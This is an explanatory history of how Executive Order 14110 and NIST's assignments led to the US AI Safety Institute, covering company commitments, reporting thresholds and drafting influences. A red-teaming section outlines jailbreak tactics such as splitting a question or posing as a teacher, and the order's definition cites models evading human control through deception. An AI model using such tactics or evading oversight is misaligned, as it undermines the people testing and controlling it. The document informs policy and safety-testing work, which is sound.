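# How the US AI Safety Institute was created in 2023: the executive order, the choice of NIST and the Bletchley announcement

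## Background: NIST, the companies' promises and the state of AI policy in 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned artificial intelligence (AI) safety tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the US Commerce Department. On 1 November, during Vice President Kamala Harris's visit to Britain, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was setting up a United States AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a similar British institute on 26 October.

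Congress passed no law to create the institute, so it depended on what a president can order alone and on what NIST already had the authority and staff to do.

### What a president can do by executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to executive branch departments and agencies. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a law in which Congress gives the president power. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

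A president can tell the Commerce Department to write guidelines, study a question, or use a power that Congress has already granted. Biden relied on a power under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. The department said on the day Biden signed the order that it would invoke the act to make developers of the most advanced models report how they test those models and guard them against theft. A president can also put existing officials on a new committee, as Biden did in section 12 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which set up a White House AI Council of cabinet secretaries and senior aides.

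Congress decides how public money is spent, an authority the Congressional Research Service calls the "power of the purse". Section 13 of Biden's order therefore makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency given new tasks but no new appropriation has to take people and money from its other work or wait for Congress.

Agencies usually know what an executive order will ask of them before the president signs it, because the president's budget office normally circulates a draft to interested agencies. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common before the Justice Department's lawyers check the result. A later president can revoke the order. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Later that month, in an order published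 in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review every policy and action that agencies had taken under it.

### NIST before October 2023

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to NIST (2009), American industry then had a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. The agency still works mainly on measurement. It develops measurement methods, uses them to test technologies, and helps industry agree on technical standards.

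Elham Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her testimony to two House subcommittees on 18 October 2023, called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" that relies on partnerships with companies, universities and other bodies. NIST can publish a method for testing an AI system, but it cannot make a company use the method, fine a company that ignores it, or stop the release of a product that fails the test. A NIST document becomes binding only when a body with the power to impose it does so, such as a legislature, a regulator or a customer writing a contract. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, describes how state legislatures have since begun to write voluntary frameworks, including NIST's, into their requirements for AI developers.

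NIST had tested automated systems for decades before chatbots. It began evaluating fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later evaluated face, iris and speaker recognition. It also ran annual contests in text search. Tabassi cited an estimate that without these contests, American internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours searching between 1999 and 2009.

NIST's best-known work on AI risk came from a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, in which Congress gave it two years to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI (Justia, *2021 US Code*, 2021). The same part of the code allows NIST to make contracts and cooperative research arrangements for its AI work (govinfo, *§ 278h–1*). NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of drafting and about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework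 has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure and manage. It applies to any kind of AI in any sector, from loan-scoring programs to chatbots, but this breadth made it less useful for the concerns of late 2023. A company could use it to organise an inquiry into whether its newest model could help someone build a weapon, but the framework doesn't provide a test for this.

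By then generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had become the main concern. On 22 June 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group of volunteers led by NIST staff. NIST asked the group to help write a version of the framework for generative systems and later to support the agency's work on testing them. About 1,000 people had joined by October. Tabassi listed four sets of guidelines in progress, covering checks on models before deployment, tracing the origin of digital content, disclosing incidents, and governance. She told the subcommittees that NIST's efforts were "only a small" portion of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require.

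### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change with every major release. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) identified the frontier by naming models then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Biden's order instead uses the legal term "dual-use foundation model" for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) that works across many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Such a model meets the definition even if safeguards make its public version refuse dangerous requests, such as a novice's request for help making a biological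 weapon.

An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluating face recognition software is fairly simple because the testers know who is in each photograph and can count the software's mistakes. There is no comparable set of correct answers for a model that will respond to almost any request, and its worst behaviour may appear only when a user deliberately looks for it. Testers therefore use red-teaming, which the order defines as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". It is usually done by people who play the attacker.

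Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse questions about chemical weapons. A red team tries to get round the refusal, perhaps by splitting the question into harmless-looking pieces or by posing as a teacher preparing a lesson. A chemist then judges whether any answers the team gets would have helped a real attacker. If so, the developer has a problem to fix before release. If the team finds nothing, the chatbot may still be unsafe, since a more skilled team might have succeeded. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, made a similar point in a July 2023 commentary (CNAS, 2023). He wrote that there was "no straightforward way" to identify all of a model's dangerous capabilities, and gave this as a reason to welcome testing by outsiders.

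The White House had already announced in May that several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would open AI systems to public evaluation that summer at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, according to CFO Dive.

### The voluntary commitments

The companies' promises on testing grew out of a meeting on 4 May 2023. Harris, Raimondo and other senior officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House readout (2023) lists three topics of discussion, including the importance of being able to "evaluate, verify, and validate" the safety of AI systems. The only promise it records is that the chief executives would keep talking to the administration. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described a more definite purpose in a June 2024 interview,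 the Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan*. He recalled that Biden and Harris had called the executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, which officials then worked out with the companies.

Biden presented the companies' voluntary commitments on 21 July. The White House's fact sheet from that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The total rose to 15 on 12 September, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

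Each company accepted eight commitments. Most concern matters other than testing, such as protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, marking AI-generated images and sound, and research on bias. Testing comes first on the list. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", with independent experts taking part, for every major public release of a new model within scope. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

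- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use
- whether it helps people to find and exploit weaknesses in software
- what it can do when connected to tools or other systems, including control of physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, though they could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

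The eight companies that signed in September accepted a slightly different text from July's. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind OpenAI could have launched its best model ever without any commitment to red-team it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the September companies signed, closes this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. It is looser in other places, because the five areas apply "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and red-teaming has to be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts.

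Nobody could enforce the companies' promises. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the July announcement that some of them called for outside oversight but left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" and wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

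### Did the companies promise the government early access?

Neither the July text nor the September text contains a promise to let the government examine or test a model before its release, though two passages come close.

The companies promised external red-teaming by "independent domain experts", whom they would choose themselves. They could choose government scientists, but the text doesn't require it. The commitment is also less explicit about timing than the White House suggested. The September fact sheet describes the companies testing their systems "before their release", while the commitment itself refers to red-teaming "for all major public releases". Everyone surely meant testing before release, since the reports were to cover a model's "fitness for deployment".

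The other passage concerns information sharing. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, such as NIST's framework, and to "engage closely with governments" in that work. The passage says such a forum "can facilitate" sharing information about emerging risks or attempts to defeat safeguards, but does not guarantee it. Even if the information were shared, it would not provide access to the models for testing.

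Buchanan's interview fits this reading. When the host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether the companies sent their reports to the government first, he said no, because the commitments were made to the public as well as to the president. He later said that companies had "promised early access to their systems", with government testing to start that summer, but he was describing their support for the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when the companies signed the 2023 commitments. The promise of early access was therefore separate from those commitments.

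### Washington in the autumn of 2023

In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected that enforceable requirements of any kind would take time, and saw the companies' voluntary commitments as a possible framework for later government action. The administration said publicly in both July and September that it was preparing an executive order.

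Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, criticized that route in his statement for the hearing at which Tabassi testified. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) objected to senators holding confidential meetings with big technology companies, and to the White House issuing reports, bills of rights and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly". He did not oppose regulation itself, but he wanted the government to know first what tools and resources it needed, and he recommended building on NIST's "smart risk management framework". Twelve days after the hearing, Biden signed another executive order, and the Commerce Department announced that experts at NIST would lead the government's technical work on AI safety.

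## What Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department and NIST to do

The phrase "AI safety institute" does not appear in the 36 Federal Register pages of Executive Order 14110. The order uses the word "institute" only for other bodies: NIST, the National Institutes of Health, at least four new AI research institutes for the National Science Foundation to establish, and possible institutes to help small businesses with AI. Section 2(a), part of the order's statement of principles, comes closest to calling for one. It states that safe AI requires standardized evaluations as well as "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before people use them. This leaves room for a new institute but doesn't create one or direct anyone to do so.

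The order gave NIST a list of things to produce but did not create a safety institute. A reluctance to create new bodies by executive order can't explain this, because Biden created others in the same order. He told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, the health department to form an AI task force, and the Energy Department to open an office coordinating AI work across its programs and 17 national laboratories.

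### The tasks in section 4.1(a)

Section 4.1(a) contains the main list of tasks. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, to coordinate with the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security and any other agency heads she thought relevant. Everything in the section was due within 270 days. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) gives the deadline as 26 July 2024.

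NIST first had to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The public working group that Raimondo had announced in June was already helping with such a document.

NIST also had to write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, which is general advice on writing software with fewer security flaws. The companion would extend this advice to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. AI developers face additional security problems because an attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from or steal its weights.

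NIST also had to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks" for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the results. The 270-day deadline applied only to launching the initiative, so NIST could meet it without finishing any benchmarks. This was probably realistic, because less than two weeks before the order, Tabassi had told Congress that NIST was doing only a small part of the necessary research.

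The red-teaming task mattered most for what came later. NIST had to establish guidelines to help AI developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, red-team their own systems. Section 4.1(a) neither directed NIST to test companies' models itself nor gave it access to them. The guidelines also had to include general advice on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. They did not have to cover AI inside national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

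Much of this guidance was still unwritten. In a request for public comment that December, NIST (2023) asked where red-teaming would be most useful, in what order a team should proceed, what mix of skills it needs, and whether small organizations could afford it. NIST also asked about the "appropriate unit of analysis", meaning whether testers should examine a model alone or the whole system around it. The choice can change the result. Suppose a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but the company's chatbot has a filter that blocks the answer. Testers who examine the model will find a serious danger that they may miss if they test only the chatbot. NIST accepted comments until 2 February 2024, which left less than six months to turn them into guidance.

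The same part of the order told NIST to develop testing environments, such as testbeds, and help make them available, in coordination with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The environments were also to support privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without exposing the individuals in it. NIST later listed the documents, software and test programs that it had released by the July deadline for the benchmark, red-teaming and testbed tasks.

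### NIST's assignments elsewhere in the order

NIST's other tasks are scattered through the order. Some have little to do with frontier models, but NIST had to work on them during the same twelve months.

The order told NIST to start working with companies that make DNA to order on specifications and best practices for screening orders. A customer could try to buy the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, and the order treats such misuse as a risk that AI could greatly increase. The order also gave NIST a year to write guidelines to help agencies judge whether differential privacy protections work. Differential privacy is a way of sharing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about one member. For instance, an agency might add small random errors to published income figures so that nobody can work out what a particular person earns. NIST released a draft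 of the guidelines on 11 December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed the order, according to NIST (2025).

The order gives the Secretary of Commerce the work on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. It also gives the Secretary the plan for promoting AI standards abroad, and it doesn't mention NIST for either task. The Commerce Department announced on 30 October that NIST would develop standards for authenticating content. In its December notice, NIST described itself as "responsible for contributing" to the synthetic content report and said it would assist with the standards plan. NIST's part in both tasks therefore came from how the department divided its work.

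The table lists the products by section of the order. Harris and Jaikaran calculated the calendar dates by counting from the day Biden signed it.

| Section | Product due | Partners | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Energy, Homeland Security, others as relevant | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | Same | 26 July 2024 |
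| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch of an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities | Same | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Red-teaming guidelines, including guidelines on managing the safety of dual-use foundation models | Same | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Testing environments, such as testbeds | Same, plus the National Science Foundation | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start of work with industry on screening DNA orders | White House science office; State and health departments consulted | 27 April 2024 |
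| 4.5(a) and (b) | Report on tools for labelling and detecting synthetic content, then guidance (assigned to the Commerce Secretary) | White House budget office, for the guidance | 26 June and 23 December 2024 |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy | None named | 29 October 2024 |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Guidelines and tools to help agencies manage risks from their own AI | White House budget and science offices | 26 June 2024 |
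| 11(b) | Plan for global work on AI standards (assigned to the Commerce Secretary) | State and others as relevant | 26 July 2024 |
| 11(c)(i) | Contribution to a handbook on AI in global development | State and the Agency for International Development, which lead | 29 October 2024 |

Most of these products were voluntary guidance, but Biden told other officials to build some of NIST's work into stronger measures. Homeland Security had to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids. White House officials then had to coordinate steps toward making all or parts of those guidelines mandatory. The budget office had to set minimum practices, based partly on the same framework, for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. A reporting rule in section 4.2 gave NIST's guidance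 more force for the companies building the most advanced models.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The reporting rule depends on the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model: a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or would after an easy modification. Such a model has also learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data (the next word in a sentence, say) and needs no human labels. The order gives three examples of the dangers:

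- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of targets
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The list begins with "such as", so a model could also qualify because of some other serious danger. The first two examples, weapons and cyberattacks, involve a person misusing the model, while the last, evading human control, is something the model itself might do.

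This definition is hard to apply before a model has been tested. A developer can count parameters before training begins but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Even a model that tests as harmless could meet the definition if it could easily be modified to become dangerous. A rule that applied only to proven dual-use models would therefore have required testing before reporting. Biden applied the reporting rule to "potential" dual-use foundation models and used computing power as a rough way to identify them.

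### The reporting rule and its threshold

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. The companies had to report on an ongoing basis about:

- their training activities and plans, including how they protect training from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company guards them
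- how the model performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", and what the company did to make it safer

The Secretary was to define which models the rule covered, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she did so, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

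Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with fast connections between the machines. Running constantly at that maximum, a cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10^26-operation reporting threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take longer.

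Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be very good at finding software flaws, and the interim rule would not cover it. A company whose model exceeded the threshold would have to report even if the model posed no special risk. The advantage of the measure is that a company can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts.

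Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that, when Biden signed the order, the threshold was "more than any model trained to date", with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below it. So the rule was aimed at the next generation of models, and at first it mainly affected companies' plans.

Companies' reports could begin after 90 days, but NIST's red-teaming guidance was not due for 270, so Biden listed what companies should report in the meantime: the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. This list closely follows the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, although the commitments also covered chemical and radiological weapons and societal risks such as bias. The interim list covers testing "that the company has conducted", so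 a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report.

### Who held the legal authority

The power to impose a reporting rule, which NIST lacked, came from the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had passed this authority to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to a BIS proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS already used this power to survey industries that matter to the military.

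BIS had to explain why a law about industrial production should cover safety tests of AI models. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needs to know which models American companies are building, whether those models are reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The connection is less direct for red-team results on biological weapons. For these, BIS argued that the government must prepare the defence industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists will use such models.

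The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take new respondents a total of about 5,000 hours a year. BIS wrote that the threshold for models was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

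In Buchanan's June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network, Haddad asked whether companies would submit their safety information through the AI Safety Institute. Buchanan replied that the information went to the Commerce Department, where the Defense Production Act authority "lives with the Bureau of Industry and Security", while the institute's standards informed what companies had to submit. He said the institute would issue guidance in July on matters such as testing for biological weapons risks, and the government would then base its questions to companies on that guidance. The order sets out the same arrangement, except that it refers to guidance from NIST.

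This gave NIST's voluntary guidance an unusual kind of influence. A company could ignore the advice on red-teaming a model without breaking any NIST rule, but it would then have to answer questions from BIS that were based on that advice. Buchanan expected companies to change their procedures as a result.

### An example: Grok 3

The rule would have covered Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 operations in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10^25, fell below it.

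If BIS's proposed system had been in force while xAI was planning and training the model, xAI would first have had to email BIS a notice of the planned training. Notices were due in January, April, July and October, and each had to cover the following six months, so a company planning a September training run would have reported it by 15 April. BIS would then have given xAI 30 days to answer detailed questions about the training and its security, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the red-team results. If the answers left something unclear, BIS could have asked follow-up questions and expected a reply within seven days.

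xAI might also have had to report its computers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* describes training on a cluster of some 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If that cluster met the threshold, BIS would have received its location and computing power.

NIST would have contributed earlier, by writing guidance. If NIST had advised developers to test whether a model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, BIS could have asked xAI to report the results and any changes it made afterwards. The order required companies to inform "the Federal Government", and the Commerce Department assigned BIS to collect the information. BIS promised to keep it confidential, and the order did not entitle NIST to a copy.

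Neither office could have used section 4.2 to stop xAI from releasing the model. Buchanan acknowledged in the interview that the rule "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also said companies had to hand over their safety information before release, but neither the order nor BIS's proposal ties a report to a release date. Because companies would notify BIS quarterly and have 30 days to answer its questions, a company could have finished its tests and released a model before BIS saw the results.

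Grok 3 also shows how little time the threshold had to take effect. According to Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, the model's main training ended in early January 2025, about two weeks before Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, within a range of roughly 10 to 80. Had the rule survived, the Commerce Department would have had to raise the threshold or deal with many more reports.

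### What the order gave to others

Harris and Jaikaran counted more than 50 federal bodies with work to do under the order, including NIST. Section 4 alone involved more than 30. The Energy Department's work overlapped most with NIST's.

Section 4.1(b) told the Energy Secretary to develop a plan within 270 days for the department's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds", and to carry it out as far as the law and available money allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats, or threaten efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, not just the models of 2023. The department also had to develop guardrails against these threats and consult AI companies, universities, civil society and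 outside evaluators as appropriate.

The Energy Department's job was in one respect more hands-on than NIST's. It was to build tools for measuring dangerous capabilities, while NIST was to write guidelines for developers and help provide places to test. Someone reading the order on 30 October could reasonably have concluded that the Energy Department would examine models for weapons risks.

The order gave Homeland Security and the Defense Department tasks they could begin without NIST's guidance. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its report to the president had to identify the types of model that might present such risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee them, including by requiring safety evaluations. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National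 Academies, which advise the government on science.

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had to report on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. The patent office had to explain how its examiners should treat inventions that people make with AI. The Secretary also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department's announcement of 30 October named NIST, BIS, the telecommunications agency and the patent office, but did not mention an institute.

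### Products and dates, but no office

Buchanan said in the Washington AI Network interview that the AI Safety Institute "came out of the executive order". That is fair as a description of its work, since the order contains the tasks, but someone still had to decide that an institute would carry them out.

Biden specified the White House AI Council's function, chair and 28 other members by their positions, but for the work in section 4.1(a), which NIST had to deliver by 26 July 2024, he named only the Commerce Secretary and the director of NIST, who already had an agency to run. He did not name an office within NIST, appoint anyone to lead the work full time, or set a number of staff or a budget. He told the government's personnel office to consider special appointments for "hiring additional staff to implement directives of this order" and to review whether agencies needed faster ways to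 hire AI specialists. Those measures could speed up hiring, but they did not fund salaries.

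## How the tasks became a named institute at NIST

The shortest official explanation of the institute's origin is in a February 2024 release from the U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. It states that the institute "was established under NIST at the direction of President Biden" to support the work the executive order had assigned to the department. The release doesn't give the date or form of Biden's direction, which could have been a signed memo, a remark in a meeting, or approval of a plan officials had already made. The other evidence consists of press reports about the drafting of the order and participants' statements after the institute was created.

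### Who drafted the order

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that later hired Reed, credited him with a "government-wide policy effort" behind both the companies' voluntary commitments and the order in its announcement *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, advised Reed. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, called Buchanan one of the order's "chief architects" in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Reich was describing events from before he joined the institute.

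Biden had been interested in AI since the spring. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, reports that Prabhakar, his science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to demonstrate it. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, describe a lesson in April at which Biden saw ChatGPT at work and AI-generated images of himself and his dog. The two accounts may describe the same event.

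An Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on the day of the signing describes months of meetings, including two cabinet discussions and two sessions of the president's science advisory council. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI with Reed at Camp David, and Reed said that the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. On 26 October, the day Sunak announced the British institute, Biden and his aides met in the Oval Office for 70 minutes, rather than the planned 30, to finalize the order. The story mentions that NIST would write safety standards but doesn't mention an institute.

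Landers and Barr write that at a cabinet meeting that autumn, Biden asked his cabinet to draft AI recommendations together, and that Commerce and Homeland Security took the lead on those about national security. Homeland Security got its new AI Safety and Security Board in the order itself, and Commerce got the institute two days later. Their account is good evidence from the time that Commerce helped shape the safety work it was given, but it doesn't show that anyone there asked for an institute.

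Elizabeth Kelly, later the institute's first director, worked on the order at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Reed called her "a driving force" behind it when Raimondo appointed her. The department's release, though, mainly associates her with the order's provisions on competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers, which had little to do with testing frontier models. She also helped lead the administration's talks on AI with allied governments. She could have learned of Britain's plans through those talks, but this is only an inference from her job.

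The roles of the officials closest to NIST are harder to establish. Section 4.1(a) of the order gave the tasks to Raimondo as Commerce Secretary, acting through Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. Prabhakar was a former director of NIST. Any of the three could have suggested putting an institute there. When Raimondo appointed Kelly, three months after the announcement, Prabhakar praised NIST's "strong track record" and Locascio wrote of the "measurement science" that the institute would develop, but these compliments are not evidence of who had argued for what.

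### Advice from Obama and RAND

Barack Obama advised the White House on AI policy through the summer of 2023. His office and Biden's confirmed this to reporters that November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023). Obama and Biden spoke by phone in June and had lunch later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with Reed, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Zients told Landers and Barr on the record that Obama's advice had been "critical".

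Landers and Barr write that Obama "helped draft" the policy, but his aides described a less direct role to them, in which he met AI company leaders, campaigners, academics and members of Congress, and passed on advice. Neither article connects him with the institute. In a statement on the day of the signing, he urged Congress to look to the order "for opportunities to fund this work", and funding soon became a problem for the institute.

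The RAND Corporation, a non-profit that does much of its research for the government, seems to have contributed to the text of the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarizes a Politico investigation from that December, which linked RAND to the order's reporting requirements. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, then wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts.

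Cruz was a hostile critic, and he spent much of his letter accusing the administration of censorship. He also reported RAND's account that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with Politico's report if other RAND staff did the drafting.

Cruz's most specific claim is that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, gave a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing. Parts of the two texts are very similar. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models, the same as the order's interim threshold. He also wanted owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government, as section 4.2 of the order requires,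 and made-to-order DNA to be screened.

But "all six" is too strong, because the order required less than Alstott proposed. He wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, with safety reviews before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. An unsafe model could be held back until its developer had fixed it. Biden's order only made companies report the results of tests they had run themselves. Alstott also wanted to require companies to protect their models from theft, but the order only required them to tell the government what protection they had.

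None of Alstott's six recommendations mentions NIST or a safety institute. Matheny's March 2023 Senate testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, mentions NIST once, as a partner in developing international standards. So even if Politico was right about every draft, RAND's published proposals would help explain the reporting rule but not the institute.

Buchanan's route into government has also attracted criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Almost all of CSET's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook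 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI and its risks, according to Cruz's letter.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". According to the article, such ties don't show that donors dictated anyone's views. Matheny had also left the White House more than a year before Biden signed the order.

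### The rival proposals

The most ambitious proposals of 2023 called for a licensing agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). A company such as OpenAI would then have needed the government's permission for its most advanced work, which the executive order only required it to report.

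On 8 September, two members of that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed their own licensing system, to be run by an independent oversight body. Blumenthal wanted "real, enforceable AI protections" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). The idea also had some support among policy researchers. CSET's executive director had told the House science committee in June that a new organization might be needed to check how people were using AI and to license AI software, according to CSET's analysis of the senators' plan.

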